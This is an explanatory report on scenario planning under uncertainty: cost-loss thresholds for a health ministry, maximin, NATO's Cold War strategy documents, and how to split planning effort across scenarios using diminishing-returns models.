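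The same question arises in climate policy, where planners can wait to learn how sensitive the climate is but cannot easily take back emissions. A worked example in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but that acting early is better when learning is slow and tipping points may be close.

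It can help to calculate separately how much delay would reduce a plan's value. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the expected cost of delayed action as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later, judged on the same evidence. Suppose that after a year's delay the influenza plan would prevent a loss of 40 instead of 50. The plan's value would fall from 6 to 4, so waiting would make sense only if the ministry expected to learn something worth more than 2.

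The official can also pay to shorten the lead time. Suppose an advance contract with a drug manufacturer costs 1 and raises the chance of being ready in time from 50 to 90 percent. Signing the contract and then waiting is worth 9.2 × 0.9 − 1 = 7.28, compared with 6 for making the full plan now and 4.6 for waiting without a contract. The ministry would also need to decide beforehand what counts as a warning, to avoid arguing about it when one arrives.

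### One plan for two futures

If A and B need the same preparations, one plan serves both. It has a 40 percent chance of preventing a loss of 50, so it is worth 0.4 × 50 − 4 = 16, compared with 12 for two separate plans. A shared plan can also be worth making when neither scenario would justify a plan alone. If each scenario had a 5 percent chance of happening, a separate plan for either would lose 1.5 on average, but a plan that worked equally well in both would gain 1.

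A shared plan is usually less effective in each scenario than a dedicated one. In the ministry's case, a shared plan is better than two dedicated plans if it prevents a loss of more than 40 in each scenario. At exactly 40, its expected net benefit is 0.4 × 40 − 4 = 12, the same as that of the two dedicated plans combined.

In *General Principles of War*, his 1748 instructions to his Prussian generals, Frederick II supposed that an enemy army had gathered at Wittenberg, close to Berlin, and listed three plans it might follow. The enemy might advance along the Elbe, but this would be difficult because it would leave the fortress of Magdeburg in its rear. It might also cross the Oder or march straight on Berlin. Frederick would respond to either of these last two moves by attacking into Saxony, so one plan could cover both.

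A plan for the average of two futures may fit neither of them, so it does not count as a shared plan. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to peak in January or July, and the ministry can hire extra nurses on three-month contracts. Each contract costs 4 and prevents a loss of 50 if it covers the peak. The average date is April, but nurses hired from March to May would miss the peak either way, so the ministry would spend 4 and prevent no loss. A contract covering January has an expected value of 0.5 × 50 − 4 = 21, and two contracts, one for each possible peak, are worth 50 − 8 = 42.

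Planning for the average is less harmful when the ministry is choosing a quantity, but it can still produce the wrong number. Suppose one future requires 2,000 extra beds and the other 8,000, again with equal probability. The average is 5,000, which is 3,000 too many or 3,000 too few. The first 2,000 beds will be useful in either future, and each of the next 6,000 has a 50 percent chance of being useful. The ministry should therefore buy 8,000 beds if a bed costs less than half of what it would save when needed, and 2,000 if it costs more than half.

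Planning for the average works best when small errors hardly matter and large ones are disastrous. Suppose a disaster will strike one of two towns 100 km apart, with equal probability, and the harm equals the square of the distance in kilometres from the relief depot. A depot halfway between the towns results in 50² = 2,500 units of harm in either case. A depot in one of the towns results in either 0 or 10,000 units, an average of 5,000.

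### Backing the favourite

A planner with limited time who backs only the most likely scenario can lose a useful plan for another that is nearly as likely. If A has a 21 percent chance and B has 19 percent, planning only for A means giving up a plan for B worth 5.5.

The objection is stronger when the planner is confident. A commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank that works on security policy, argues that specific scenarios become more useful to military planners as they grow more certain of them, but that even with reasonable certainty, planners should not ignore other plausible threats. The threshold sets a limit on this advice, and that limit doesn't depend on how far A is ahead of B. If A had a probability of 80 percent and B 15 percent, the plan for B would still be worth 3.5. If B fell to 5 percent, the official should drop the plan for B, because 5 percent is below the 8 percent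 threshold.

Even an official who can afford only one plan should compare what each is worth, because a plan for a less likely scenario can be worth more than a plan for the most likely one. If each plan costs 4, a plan that prevents a loss of 50 in a scenario with a 25 percent chance is worth 8.5 (0.25 × 50 − 4), while a plan that prevents a loss of 100 in a scenario with a 15 percent chance is worth 11 (0.15 × 100 − 4).

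### Planning for everything

A common military objection is that preparing for every danger leaves a country ready for none. Frederick II wrote that "he who wants to defend everything defends nothing", though in the same chapter he also told his generals that "one must foresee everything". He was writing about a state at war with much stronger enemies, and he advised giving up one province and concentrating the army against one enemy at a time. His generals faced a tighter limit than a ministry that can buy two kinds of drug, because an army in one province cannot defend another.

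The 8 percent threshold limits how many plans the ministry can justify. The probabilities of incompatible scenarios cannot add up to more than 100 percent, so at most 12 scenarios can meet the threshold, and most lists will contain far fewer that do.

The objection is right that plans can weaken one another. Staff who have to learn two plans may carry out both badly, and officials who hear too many warnings may stop acting on them. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, accounted for this problem by adding the probability that people act on a warning to the cost-loss model. In the ministry's case, two plans are worth more than one only if each still prevents a loss of more than 35. At 35, each is worth 0.4 × 35 − 8 = 6, so together they are worth 12, the same as one good plan. Two plans that each kept 80 percent of their effect would be worth more than one good plan, but two that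 each kept only half would be worth less.

### Very small probabilities

Multiplying probability by loss seems to lead to Pascal's wager, and nothing in the formula prevents this. If a scenario has a one-in-a-billion chance and a plan would prevent a loss of 100 billion, the formula gives the plan a value of 100 − 4 = 96.

The official can more easily check whether the plan for A is worthwhile. At a probability of 20 percent, it is worthwhile if it prevents a loss of more than 20, which the official can compare with the damage from past influenza pandemics. At one in a billion, a plan would have to prevent a loss of more than 4 billion. The official would have no record to compare that with, and the probability could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

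There could also be a billion incompatible stories, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, and no ministry could pay for a separate plan for each. If some preparation prevents a catastrophe in one story, someone can usually invent another in which the same preparation causes one. Without evidence about which story is more likely, the expected harm may cancel the expected benefit, as it did when the plan for A made B worse.

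These arguments do not apply to every scenario below 8 percent. A plan that would prevent a loss of 1,000 in a 1 percent scenario is worth 0.01 × 1,000 − 4 = 6, as much as the plan for A. Good evidence for a probability of 1 percent is much easier to find than good evidence for one in a billion, and a plan like this is worth making when there is good evidence for the 1 percent.

### Minimising the worst case

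A cautious official might prefer the maximin rule, which ignores averages and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi argued that this rule "would lead to absurd decisions" in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a reply to the philosopher John Rawls. His example is a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job in the city or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, which carries a very small chance of death, so someone who looked only at the worst case would have to take the dull job.

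Suppose A and B would each cause a loss of 100 without a plan, and every other future would cause less. With both plans, the worst outcome is 100 − 50 + 8 = 58, so a ministry official using maximin would buy them even if each scenario had a one-in-a-million chance. If the ministry could afford only one plan, the same official would buy neither, because a plan for A would not reduce the loss in B, and its cost would raise the total there from 100 to 104. The official would also buy nothing if some other catastrophe would cause a loss of 500 that no plan could reduce, because buying both plans would raise the worst case to 508.

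A cautious planner does not have to use maximin. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that occurs on average one day in 30. Protecting against it for a day costs a tenth of the loss. Someone who protected every day would never suffer the hazard unprepared, but would spend three times what someone who never protected would lose on average.

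Stephenson then compares users of an imperfect warning system. A user who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on about 8 percent of days without the hazard, while one who wants to avoid a very bad month should accept them on about 23 percent. So a planner who especially fears large losses has good reason to act at lower probabilities, but not at every probability.

The health official can do this by giving large losses extra weight. If a loss of 50 in a pandemic matters as much as 100 units of ordinary spending, the plan's threshold falls from 8 to 4 percent. Similarly, Laugesen and colleagues (2023), who study river forecasts, point out that the standard measure, relative economic value, assumes users care only about the average, whereas expected utility theory can allow for risk-averse users.

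Maximin is easier to defend when nobody can give even a rough range for the probabilities. An official who can put the probability of A between 10 and 25 percent knows enough to make a better choice than maximin would give.

### A checklist

The official can put each scenario through these questions in order.

1. What would a plan cost, including any harm it does in every future, and how much loss would it prevent beyond what existing preparations would? Divide the cost by the loss prevented to find the threshold.
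2. Would one plan work well in another scenario too? If it would be worth more than two separate plans, treat it as a shared plan and add the probabilities of the two scenarios.
3. Is the probability above the threshold? If the whole plausible range is below it, make no plan. If the range includes the threshold, look for better evidence or a cheaper plan.
4. Would the plan make another scenario worse? Subtract that harm, multiplied by the other scenario's probability. If the result is below zero, change the plan to remove the conflict, or drop it.
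5. Could the ministry finish the plan before the scenario arrives? If not, look for a faster version, and make no plan if there isn't one.
6. If the ministry waited, how likely is it that a warning would come in time? If waiting is worth more, postpone the plan and pay now only for steps that shorten the lead time.
7. Would the plan still work well alongside the ministry's other plans? If it would weaken them by more than it is worth, drop it. Otherwise make it now, as a shared plan if it passed question 2 and as a dedicated plan if it did not.

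## Cold War planning for different Soviet attacks

Cold War planners, unlike the health official, had an opponent who watched their preparations and could respond to them. Many worked for NATO, the military alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949. From 1955 they faced the Warsaw Pact, the alliance led by the Soviet Union. NATO has since published its main strategy documents from the 1950s and 1960s. These documents describe which attacks the planners feared, which they thought more likely, and what they wanted to have ready.

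### The attacks on NATO's list

The fullest list is in NATO's *Overall Strategic Concept for the Defense of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1968), usually called MC 14/3 after its Military Committee number. The committee, made up of the member countries' chiefs of staff, described eight options open to the Warsaw Pact:

- an all-out nuclear attack
- a major attack on all of NATO's European regions at once
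- a major attack on one or two regions
- a campaign at sea only
- a limited attack on one country
- harassment or blockade of West Berlin, or an attack on it
- covert action
- threats backed by military demonstrations

The committee ranked the options by likelihood but gave no percentages. It considered actions at the lower end of the scale, such as pressure on Berlin, more probable. It thought a deliberate limited or major attack was unlikely as long as Soviet leaders kept believing that NATO would resist and that the United States could devastate their country even after a surprise attack. It did not rule out a war starting by accident or miscalculation.

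The table groups the options into the four cases that planners treated most differently.

| Attack | How likely planners thought it | Main preparations |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise nuclear strike on the United States | Unlikely while the United States could retaliate | Warning radars, bombers on alert, missiles in silos and submarines |
| Conventional invasion of Western Europe | "Remote" in 1954; later likelier than a strike on the United States, but still unlikely | Troops near the German border, reinforcements from America |
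| Nuclear war in Europe | In 1954, the form any war was expected to take; by 1968, something a conventional war might turn into | Nuclear artillery, short-range missiles, nuclear mines |
| Pressure on Berlin | Among the most probable | Allied plans to keep the routes to the city open |

President Kennedy gave one of the period's few numerical estimates of the chance of nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 he put it at "between one in three and even", as his adviser Theodore Sorensen later recalled. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, quotes Sorensen's own view that nobody could put a figure on it, though Sorensen added that he would have called it better than even on one night of the crisis and well below a third at other times. These judgments were made during an emergency, so they are weak evidence of the chance of war in an ordinary year.

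### War in Europe

NATO first tried to match the Soviet army. In February 1952 its members agreed to have 96 divisions by 1954, with almost half ready on the first day of a war and the rest within 90 days. They could not afford it, and the United States turned to nuclear weapons as a cheaper substitute, according to Pedlow's *NATO Strategy Documents 1949-1969*. But Matthew Ridgway, NATO's commander in Europe, reported in 1953 that a nuclear war would require larger forces, because so many soldiers would die. His successor ordered a new study, which led to the document known as MC 48.

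NATO (1954) expected any war to begin with a surprise atomic attack, possibly with only minutes of warning. The planners saw a "remote possibility" that the Soviets would invade without atomic weapons in the hope that NATO would not use them either. They thought it remote because NATO could not stop such an invasion by conventional means and would therefore use atomic weapons at once. Soviet leaders would know this, so their only hope of winning was to destroy NATO's atomic forces first.

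MC 48 therefore set out the same response to both kinds of invasion, which makes it a shared plan in this report's terms. It also seemed to solve the problem of being outnumbered by the Soviets, who the planners expected would have at least twice as many ground troops. An army that concentrates to break through a defended line is a good target for atomic weapons, and spreading out to avoid them makes its attack less effective.

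The shared plan suited small attacks badly, because a threat to start a nuclear war over a border raid is hard to believe and an opponent might risk the raid. NATO's *Overall Strategic Concept for the Defense of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1957), or MC 14/2, partly corrected this. The Military Committee now thought that Soviet leaders feared general war and would probably prefer limited operations. General war was "not the most likely eventuality", but it was the greatest threat to the members' survival, so preparing for it still had first priority. The committee weighed probability against harm, as the health official does, without putting a number on either.

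MC 14/2 also required forces that could deal with raids and local attacks without necessarily using nuclear weapons. But if the Soviets widened or prolonged such a fight, NATO would use all its weapons and forces. The Dutch representative called this "too categorical" before he agreed to the document. Pedlow thinks the label "massive retaliation", which historians often apply to the 1957 strategy, fits MC 48 better, because MC 14/2 left some room for smaller responses.

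By the time of MC 14/3, NATO had three responses to an attack. *Direct defence* meant defeating an attack at the level the enemy had chosen, and was intended mainly to deter small attacks. *Deliberate escalation* meant raising the stakes step by step, for instance by opening another front or using a few nuclear weapons, and was intended mainly to deter larger attacks. *General nuclear response*, the last resort, meant massive strikes on the Soviet Union. This strategy, called "flexible response", replaced one that NATO had advocated for about ten years. According to a NATO history page, Kennedy's assassination and American difficulties in Vietnam contributed to the delay in adopting flexible response.

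Soviet observers noted that NATO's exercises in the early 1960s had only one or a few days of conventional fighting before someone used nuclear weapons. By the late 1970s, the conventional phase had grown to about a week.

The conventional plan had to allow for uncertainty about how much warning NATO would get. MC 14/3 said that weeks or even months of political tension would probably come before an attack, but that it was too risky to base the whole defence on this. It called for enough troops in place to meet an attack with little or no warning, and for reinforcements that could use whatever warning came. The best-known rehearsals of reinforcement were the REFORGER (Return of Forces to Germany) exercises, in which American units crossed the Atlantic to join the defence. NATO had the resources to make some preparations early and leave others until there were signs of an attack.

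Some of this preparation was meant to reassure allies. Michaels (2020), in *Visions of the next war or reliving the last one*, argues that early NATO officials could not think of a scenario in which the Soviet Union conquered Western Europe and then defeated the United States, and they believed that this alone was enough to deter Moscow. But it did little to reassure Europeans, who did not want to live under Soviet occupation while they waited for an American army to free them. NATO therefore planned to fight as far east as possible.

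### A surprise strike on the United States

Michaels identifies two scenarios that dominated American strategic thought during the Cold War. In one, a war in Europe escalates to the use of nuclear weapons. In the other, Soviet missiles destroy American missiles in their silos, bombers on the ground and submarines in port. Soviet leaders then threaten to destroy American cities unless the United States accepts a ceasefire.

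The United States would have had extremely little time to respond to a Soviet attack, so it built radars to detect one, kept some bombers ready to take off within minutes, and put missiles in hardened silos and in submarines at sea. Its first unified nuclear war plan, SIOP-62, had 16 options that depended on the amount of warning. In the first, the forces on alert would launch immediately. The last assumed that there would be 28 hours to launch everything. The next version of the plan allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

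Supporters of new weapons also cited the scenario. Early in the Nixon administration, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird used it to argue for Safeguard, a system for shooting down missiles aimed at American silos. In the following years, others used it to argue for the MX, a new missile meant to survive a first strike. One supporter, William Van Cleave, called the scenario "the only prudent" one on which to base strategic forces.

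### Pressure on Berlin

West Berlin was an enclave inside East Germany, and the Soviets had blockaded it in 1948 and 1949. When a second crisis began a decade later, the United States, Britain and France formed a planning group called LIVE OAK to prepare joint responses. West Germany joined in 1961.

NATO's own Berlin plans included sending a force as large as a corps (tens of thousands of soldiers) into East Germany, and some options involved nuclear weapons. Michaels doubts that the allies would have agreed to carry out the plans. William Kaufmann, an American strategist who took part in the discussions, recalled that the allies would not touch the nuclear option "with a 40-foot pole".

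The less likely a plan is to be carried out, the higher its threshold. Suppose a plan, like the ministry's, costs 4 and would prevent a loss of 50, but there is only a one-in-five chance that the allies would agree to use it. It would then prevent a loss of 10 on average, so its threshold would rise from 8 to 40 percent. The Berlin plans may still have had some value as a bluff, because Soviet leaders could not be sure that the allies would refuse to use them.

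In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling ran war games about Berlin for American officials. One began with an uprising in East Berlin and West German police rushing to help the rebels. Schelling kept adding new events, but the players kept calming the crisis down. He later said the most impressive thing about the games was how hard it was to keep the crisis going. This is some evidence that a Berlin crisis was less likely to become a nuclear war than many feared, although the players knew nobody would die if they misjudged it.

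### Preparations that helped or hindered one another

Long-range nuclear forces were useful in every case because they discouraged a strike on the United States and supported NATO's threats in Europe. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought the United States had to be able to deter an attack on itself before it could protect anyone else. Intelligence and alert systems also served several plans, and many of NATO's conventional units had tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons for use on or near the battlefield.

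Other preparations competed for the same weapons. The clearest evidence is in *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986), an assessment by the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence. Soviet commanders planned to hold back some aircraft, missiles and artillery for a possible nuclear strike, which left less firepower for the conventional attack. The share held back would rise as the fighting went on. In a hypothetical case, a commander with 1,000 aircraft reserves 200 of them, or 20 percent. If half of the other 800 are lost, the same 200 are a third of what remains.

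The timing made this worse, because Soviet planners expected NATO to turn to nuclear weapons when its defences along the Weser or the Rhine were about to break. They would therefore move resources to their nuclear forces just when their armies most needed help to cross those rivers. They also couldn't avoid the problem by keeping every nuclear unit at full readiness from the start, because units become less effective when kept on high alert for long periods.

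Attention was also limited. Blackwell (2020) reports in *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance* that the United States held only nine land-based nuclear exercises between 1961 and 1970 because the Vietnam War disrupted the programme. From 1950 to 1990, the two superpowers held more than 200.

NATO's planners also dropped one scenario. In 1954 and 1957 they wanted forces that could keep fighting after the first nuclear exchange, in a second phase of unknown length. In MC 14/3 they advised against reserving forces for this phase, because nobody could foresee what the situation would be. They kept only a minimum capacity for survival measures, public order and control of land and sea areas.

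### What the Soviet side was planning

Researchers working for the Pentagon interviewed former senior Soviet defence officials shortly before and after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their 1995 study, which Burr and Savranskaya published, concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness. A surprise first strike was never part of Soviet military doctrine. A 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he had to press a button and asked whether it was "definitely an exercise".

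Soviet generals kept the option of *preemption*, which means striking an enemy who is already preparing to launch nuclear weapons. According to the interviews, Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. But the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence still thought in 1986 that Soviet doctrine strongly favoured it, so the change may not have reached military planning.

If war came, the Soviet generals preferred to fight with conventional forces because they believed theirs were stronger than NATO's. But the CIA analysts noticed that the better a Soviet invasion went, the more likely NATO was to use nuclear weapons to stop it, and the more likely the Soviets were to launch a massive strike first. No major Warsaw Pact exercise had simulated an advance beyond the Rhine without one side using nuclear weapons.

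Blackwell takes a darker view of similar evidence. In almost every Soviet nuclear exercise, the Soviets struck first, as soon as their intelligence concluded that NATO was about to. He believes the official story, in which NATO always started the war, concealed an intention to strike first. But exercises are weak evidence of intentions, because each side learned from the other's. Soviet planners expected a war to turn nuclear quickly, partly because NATO's exercises usually did.

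This disagreement affects what NATO should have prepared. Putting more forces on alert would have been a sensible precaution if Soviet leaders planned to strike first whatever NATO did, but it could have started the war if they would strike only when they thought NATO was about to. The CIA analysts thought Soviet commanders were not confident they could tell whether NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, which made this danger greater.

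Both sides also prepared for attacks that the other probably did not intend. Soviet war scenarios began with a NATO invasion of Eastern Europe, which Western officials regarded as absurd. Almost all the Soviet interviewees said the United States had been preparing a first strike. One reason was that American missile silos stood close together under what looked like thin cover. Soviet generals concluded that the missiles would not survive an attack, so they must be meant for a first strike.

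The interviews are limited as evidence because the officials were recalling events from years earlier and had reason to describe their own side as defensive. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not convinced by its claim that the arms industry, rather than the generals, had driven the Soviet build-up. There is even less evidence for the early Cold War. Michaels found no sign that NATO based its assumptions about Soviet plans in those years on hard evidence of the plans themselves.

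### Scenarios without politics

Michaels's main criticism of the first-strike scenario is that its authors worked out how the Soviets would attack but hardly asked why. In *Politically unthinkable* he proposes four questions for any scenario of this kind:

1. What political aim would nuclear weapons achieve better than other means?
2. What has changed so much that leaders would now do what they have avoided since 1945?
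3. Who would make the decision, and how?
4. What would those leaders expect the world to look like afterwards?

Michaels finds only vague answers in the American literature to the question of what the Soviets would hope to gain from a nuclear attack on the United States. In one version, they want the United States to leave Europe. In another, by the physicist Edward Teller, they want to confine American influence to the western hemisphere or even to English-speaking North America. Nobody explained how killing millions of Americans would persuade the survivors to agree. Michaels thinks the scenario survived partly because it justified a much larger nuclear arsenal and helped opponents of arms control.

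The scenario also had technical problems. Less than 20 percent of the American nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union were on land-based missiles, so even a perfect strike on the silos would have left thousands of weapons. The scenario's supporters replied that the Soviets could protect their people by evacuating the cities. But a 1977 American government study estimated that an evacuation would take three to seven days, which would have warned the United States of the attack. Michaels considers these objections strong but argues that they kept the debate on technical matters, where supporters could always offer an answer.

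Kahn answered critics who called such scenarios implausible with an example. He had once asked colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and the result seemed too implausible to use. Michaels responds that analysts still have to reason from how states have behaved in the past. He adds that anyone who assumes an irrational enemy must also explain why one more missile would deter that enemy. Kahn's example shows that a war can happen without a convincing scenario in advance, but it cannot show that a particular war has more than a very small probability.

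Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, gave a better reply. He said he had always found the first-strike scenario "difficult to believe or to imagine", but that it had to be considered. He never felt that the United States would let the balance of weapons shift so far that such a strike became plausible. On this view, the scenario was implausible partly because the United States had prepared for it, so critics cannot use its implausibility as a reason to stop preparing.

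Brown's reply is a good argument for having enough weapons that would survive an attack, but a weaker one for Safeguard or the MX, because thousands of weapons in submarines and bombers would have survived without them. Michaels accepts that fear of nuclear weapons restrains governments, but criticises claims that governments need particular new weapons. Planners could therefore accept both arguments, keeping the submarines while scrutinising the next missile much more closely.

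### When a plan changes the odds

MC 14/3 held that being able to defend against a particular attack helps to deter it. It also warned that NATO's weakness on its northern and southern edges could attract an attack there. Both points mean that the probability of each attack depends on NATO's plan, which the threshold rule does not allow for.

Suppose an opponent can launch attack A, attack B or neither. Each attack causes a loss of 100 if there is no defence against it and 50 if there is one, and each defence costs 4. With no defences, each attack has a 20 percent chance of happening. The table compares an opponent who reacts to the defences with a danger that does not. All the figures are invented.

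| Defences | Average loss plus cost if the odds stay at 20% each | Odds if the opponent reacts | Average loss plus cost if the opponent reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | A 20%, B 20% | 40 |
| Against A only | 34 | A 5%, B 35% | 41.5 |
| Against both | 28 | A 5%, B 5% | 13 |

If the odds are fixed, each defence is worth 6, whether or not the other exists. But if the opponent reacts, defending only against A is worse than having no defence, because the opponent switches to B. Adding the defence against B then saves 28.5. So when the opponent reacts, two plans can be worth making together even if neither is worth making alone. This is the strongest reason for NATO's attempt to cover the whole range of attacks.

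The result depends on how much of the threat moves from A to B. If the defence against A cut the probability of A to 5 percent and left B at 20 percent, the defence would be worth 13.5, more than twice its value against a virus.

Deterrence also makes success hard to recognise. Once both defences exist, A has only a 5 percent chance, so an auditor using the threshold rule would value the defence against it at 0.05 × 50 − 4 = −1.5 and recommend cutting it. Cutting it would raise the chance of A again. The auditor should compare the probability of A with and without the defence, but nobody can observe the second number. The absence of a Soviet invasion is consistent with NATO having deterred one and also with Soviet leaders never having wanted one.

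Preparations can also make an attack more likely. In the 1980s the United States deployed the Pershing II, a missile that could reach deep into Warsaw Pact territory within seven or eight minutes. Soviet planners saw it as another reason to strike first if they thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. If a defence against A raised the chance of A from 20 to 30 percent and left B unchanged, the defence's value would fall from 6 to 1.

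Deterrence depends on the opponent's opinion of a weapon. American exercises showed that two of the army's tactical nuclear weapons, a nuclear mine and the Davy Crockett recoilless rifle, were almost useless, but Blackwell reports that Soviet planners were convinced both were highly effective.

### How well the comparison fits

The Cold War case meets the three conditions for separate plans. The stakes were extremely high. Divisions, radars and missiles take years to build, while warning of an attack might have come only minutes ahead. Different attacks also required different preparations, since a radar in the Arctic would not help stop tanks in Germany and a submarine could not reopen a road to Berlin.

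The comparison is weaker on probabilities, because no NATO document gives any form of attack a 20 percent chance, and MC 14/3 calls the most destructive ones unlikely. NATO's planning is therefore better evidence that planners will prepare for improbable disasters than that every 20 percent scenario deserves a plan.

The attacks were also not really incompatible. A blockade of Berlin could have led to a conventional war, and that war could have turned nuclear. NATO's planners expected such sequences, and in 1957 they listed limited operations that escalated as one way a general war might start. Because one war could include several of these attacks, a planner could not simply add up their probabilities. Sorting wars by how they began would solve this, but nuclear preparations would then matter in several scenarios.

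The largest difference between military planning and planning for natural dangers is that military planners face an opponent. Leaving one kind of attack uncovered may invite it, but a health ministry that prepares only for influenza does not make a coronavirus pandemic more likely. NATO's reason for covering every gap therefore does not apply to natural dangers, and the official can leave a scenario without a plan if its threshold is too high. That reason applies better to criminals, hackers and hostile governments, who can look for gaps.

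The United States paid for bombers, silos, submarines, radars and an army in Germany at the same time, but its allies could not afford the divisions they had promised in 1952. In the mid-1950s Britain pressed NATO to rely almost entirely on nuclear weapons to save money. Most planners have far less money than a superpower, so they may have to leave some plans unmade even if they accept the argument for separate plans.

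## Dividing planning effort among the scenarios

Under the threshold rule, the ministry either makes a plan or does without one, but planning work can often be divided. The ministry's analysts can spend any part of the year on influenza and the rest on coronaviruses, and each extra week makes the ministry a little better prepared. Once the official knows which scenarios deserve work, he or she must decide how much of a fixed budget each should get.

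### Hanson's claim

Robin Hanson replied to his critics that thinkers should spread their attention across scenarios more evenly than the probabilities are spread. His argument relies on *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit of effort on a scenario adds less than the one before.

He made the argument in *Idea Talkers Clump*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. In it he offered a bet that would pay him $1,000 if emulations were the first human-level AI and cost him $100 if another kind came first. He would break even if emulations had a 1 in 11 chance of coming first, so he presumably thought their chance was at least 9 percent. He wrote that even if emulations were only 1 percent as likely as ordinary AI, much more than 1 percent of thinkers should study them.

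Hanson later withdrew the general claim in a note added to the post. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, had reminded him that if value grows with the logarithm of effort, the best amount of effort for each scenario is proportional to its probability. Returns diminish in that case too, yet the best division is no more even than the probabilities. Whether Hanson's claim holds therefore depends on how fast returns diminish.

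### The general rule

Anders Sandberg tested the claim with a simple model in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* The planner divides an effort budget of 1 among the scenarios. One scenario then happens, and the payoff is the square root of the share it received. Effort spent on the other scenarios is wasted. A scenario that received a quarter of the budget yields half the payoff of one that received all of it.

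The same reasoning works for other kinds of diminishing returns. Suppose that a scenario has received effort a, and that the next small unit of effort would be worth a^(−η) if the scenario happened. The number η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish. At the best split, the planner cannot gain by moving a little effort from one scenario to another, so the next unit must have the same expected value in both:

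P_A × a_A^(−η) = P_B × a_B^(−η)

Here P_A and P_B are the probabilities of the two scenarios. Rearranging gives the ratio of their shares:

a_A ÷ a_B = (P_A ÷ P_B)^(1/η)

So the best share for each scenario is proportional to P^(1/η).

In *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (2019), Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister proved a more general version of the rule above for a gambler who divides all her money among the horses in a race. If every horse has the same odds, their formula reduces to that rule. They also showed that when returns do not diminish, she should put everything on one horse.

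With square-root returns, η is ½ and the shares are proportional to P². A scenario twice as likely as another should get four times the effort, because the value of the next unit halves only when effort quadruples. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value, so the value of the next unit halves when effort doubles. Then η is 1 and the shares are proportional to P. The shares are more even than the probabilities only if η is greater than 1, so Hanson's claim requires this as an extra premise.

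### The 20/20/60 example

In the health official's example, suppose first that one programme of work would serve the whole 60 percent residual, so that it counts as a single scenario alongside influenza (A) and a coronavirus (B). With square-root returns, the official squares the three probabilities to get 0.04, 0.04 and 0.36, which add up to 0.44. Dividing each square by that total gives about 9 percent of the effort to A, 9 percent to B and 82 percent to the residual.

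More realistically, suppose the residual consists of twelve scenarios at 5 percent each, and each needs different work. Their squares add to only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, so the new total is 0.11. A and B now get about 36 percent each, and the other twelve share 27 percent.

The table compares three kinds of returns. In the last row, the value of the next unit of effort falls to a quarter each time effort doubles, so η is 2.

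| Returns | Share proportional to | Residual as one scenario: A / B / residual | Residual as twelve scenarios: A / B / other twelve together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | P² | 9 / 9 / 82 | 36 / 36 / 27 |
| Logarithmic | P | 20 / 20 / 60 | 20 / 20 / 60 |
| Faster-diminishing (η = 2) | √P | 27 / 27 / 46 | 12.5 / 12.5 / 75 |

The way the official groups the residual makes no difference with logarithmic returns, but with square-root returns it changes influenza's share from 9 to 36 percent. The list of scenarios therefore matters even when it does not bias the official's probabilities.

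The next table gives the average payoff of several ways to divide the budget, with square-root returns.

| Division of effort | Residual as one scenario | Residual as twelve scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Best split | 0.663 | 0.332 |
| In proportion to probability | 0.644 | 0.313 |
| Everything on the likeliest scenario | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Equal split | 0.577 | 0.267 |

Planning for only one scenario is better than splitting effort equally if that scenario has a 60 percent chance, but it is the worst choice in the table if no scenario has more than a 20 percent chance.

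Dividing effort in proportion to probability gives a payoff only 3 percent below the best possible in the first case and 6 percent below it in the second. This division is optimal if returns are logarithmic. An official who does not know how fast returns diminish could reasonably start with it.

People may lean towards dividing their effort equally. *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* describes an experiment in which participants could take samples from several options before choosing one. They spread their samples too evenly, but this reduced their results by only 3.5 percent on average. An equal split would reduce the official's results more, by 13 percent in the first case and 19 percent in the second, because the official already knows that some scenarios are more likely than others.

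### Which returns to expect

Cotton-Barratt argues that returns in a research field tend to be logarithmic over a wide range. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that scientists were making first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has also stayed roughly level while spending has risen exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt is not sure that diminishing returns fully explain this.

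Cotton-Barratt explains the pattern by the range of difficulty among a field's problems. Suppose the official's analysts have ten questions that would take a day each, ten that would take ten days each and ten that would take a hundred days each. If they start with the easiest, the first ten answers take 10 days of work, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch takes ten times as much work as the one before, as with logarithmic returns. The argument assumes that harder questions are not more valuable on average, and that no single answer is worth far more than the rest.

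Analysts who cannot tell which questions are easy may work on all of them at once. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, 100 problems have equal value and each is 5 percent harder than the last. When total effort rises from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of the next unit falls by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. When returns diminish more slowly, there is more reason to concentrate on the likelier scenarios. But Cotton-Barratt suspects that the difference is partly an artefact, because the simulated analysts run out of questions, while real research usually raises new ones.

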